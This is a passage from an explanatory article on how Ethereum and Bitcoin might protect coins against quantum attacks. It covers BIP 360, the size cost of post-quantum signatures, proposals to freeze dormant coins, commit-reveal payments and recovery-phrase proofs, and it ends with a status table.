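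The results give Ethereum's choice some support, but less than Drake's argument might suggest. Anthropic said they lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which ML-DSA uses, but it still considers the two standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available. The other three papers increased its confidence in lattices without the extra structure. None of this is evidence about how strong Keccak is. The new method also needs a large quantum computer, so it doesn't show that lattices would fail to an attack run on ordinary computers, which is the kind bunker mode is meant for.

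### Bitcoin's proposals

Bitcoin has several upgrade proposals but no date for an upgrade. The best known, BIP 360, would create a new type of address that works like Taproot but does not expose a key. Its outputs would contain only the fingerprint of the owner's list of spending conditions. A thief reading the ledger would have no key to attack until the owner used one of those conditions to spend the coins.

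BIP 360 adds little by itself for someone who already holds coins at an unused bc1q address, because that address also hides its key. It doesn't include a new signature scheme, but it prepares for one. An owner could put two conditions in the list, one requiring today's signature and the other a post-quantum signature, and use the second if today's scheme were broken. Bitcoin would need a further upgrade to support post-quantum signatures. Coins at exposed addresses would gain nothing until their owners moved them.

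The size of post-quantum signatures is a bigger problem for Bitcoin than for Ethereum, because Bitcoin has no agreed plan for compressing them. Under the current size limit, a Bitcoin block can hold about 7,000 simple payments. It could hold about 950 if each payment used ML-DSA-44. With the smallest signatures in NIST's hash-based standard, it could hold about 480, or roughly 69,000 payments a day worldwide. Developers could raise the limit, but a dispute over block size led Bitcoin Cash to split from Bitcoin in 2017.

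Even Taproot, an uncontroversial change, took almost two years to go from a published specification in January 2020 to activation in November 2021. At that pace, an upgrade fully specified this month would take effect in autumn 2028, near the end of the period in which Drake expects attacks to become possible. Owners would then still have to move their coins.

### Telling an owner from a thief

Many owners won't move their coins in time, and some are dead or have lost their keys. In an interview, *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* (2025), Drake estimated that 5% to 15% of all bitcoin could not be moved and would be vulnerable to an attack. He said Bitcoin's users can either agree to freeze those coins or leave them for whoever breaks the keys first. Freezing prevents thieves from selling hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of bitcoin, but it violates the principle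 that nobody can take away an owner's coins, which is much of Bitcoin's appeal.

If users disagreed, the currency could split in two, and every holder would have coins on both sides. Drake expected large investors to sell the version they disliked and so decide which one survived. Ethereum has the same problem on a smaller scale, and its community hasn't decided what to do about dormant accounts either.

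People in bunker mode could also lose their coins to a freeze. Drake suggested, as an example of a neutral rule, treating any coin that had not moved since Bitcoin's second halving, in July 2016, as burnt. Applied literally, this rule would destroy coins that had been left behind a hidden key since 2015. Another plan, which the security engineer Jameson Lopp and others published in 2025, would reject all elliptic-curve signatures about five years after post-quantum addresses became available. That would block spending from hidden-key addresses too, so owners would have to move their coins before the deadline.

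There are gentler options, because an owner often knows something that a thief can't compute. The owner of a hidden key knows the public key before anyone else. Bitcoin developers have proposed using this in a two-step payment:

1. The owner publishes a hash of the public key combined with the payment they intend to make.
2. Once that hash is deep in the ledger, the owner reveals the key and the payment, and nodes accept the payment only if it matches.

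A thief who first sees the key in the second step is too late to publish a matching hash. This would let people leave bunker mode safely even after the curve had failed completely. It wouldn't help anyone whose key was already exposed, because a thief could also publish a hash, as could anyone with the account's xpub.

Owners whose public keys are exposed may be able to rely on their recovery phrase instead, since a thief who has broken a key still can't work out the phrase from it. In 2024 Buterin outlined an emergency plan for Ethereum in which the network would undo the thefts, disable ordinary signatures, and let owners regain their accounts by proving that they know the phrase without revealing it. Lopp's plan allows for something similar on Bitcoin. Such proofs could rescue Daniel's 15 exposed ETH as long as he keeps his phrase secret, but not Satoshi's coins, because Bitcoin wallets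 did not use recovery phrases in 2009.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Coins with exposed keys | Coins with hidden keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account signatures on Ethereum (EIP-8141) | Developers' priority for Hegotá | Protected if the owner switches before a thief acts | Protected once the owner switches |
| BIP 360 on Bitcoin | Draft, no date | No help until the owner moves them | Little help without new signatures |
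| Freezing old coins | Under discussion, no date | Neither thieves nor owners can spend | Depends on the rule |
| Two-step payments on Bitcoin | Proposal, no date | No help | The owner can spend safely |
| Proof of the recovery phrase | Proposal, no date | The owner may recover them | The owner may recover them |
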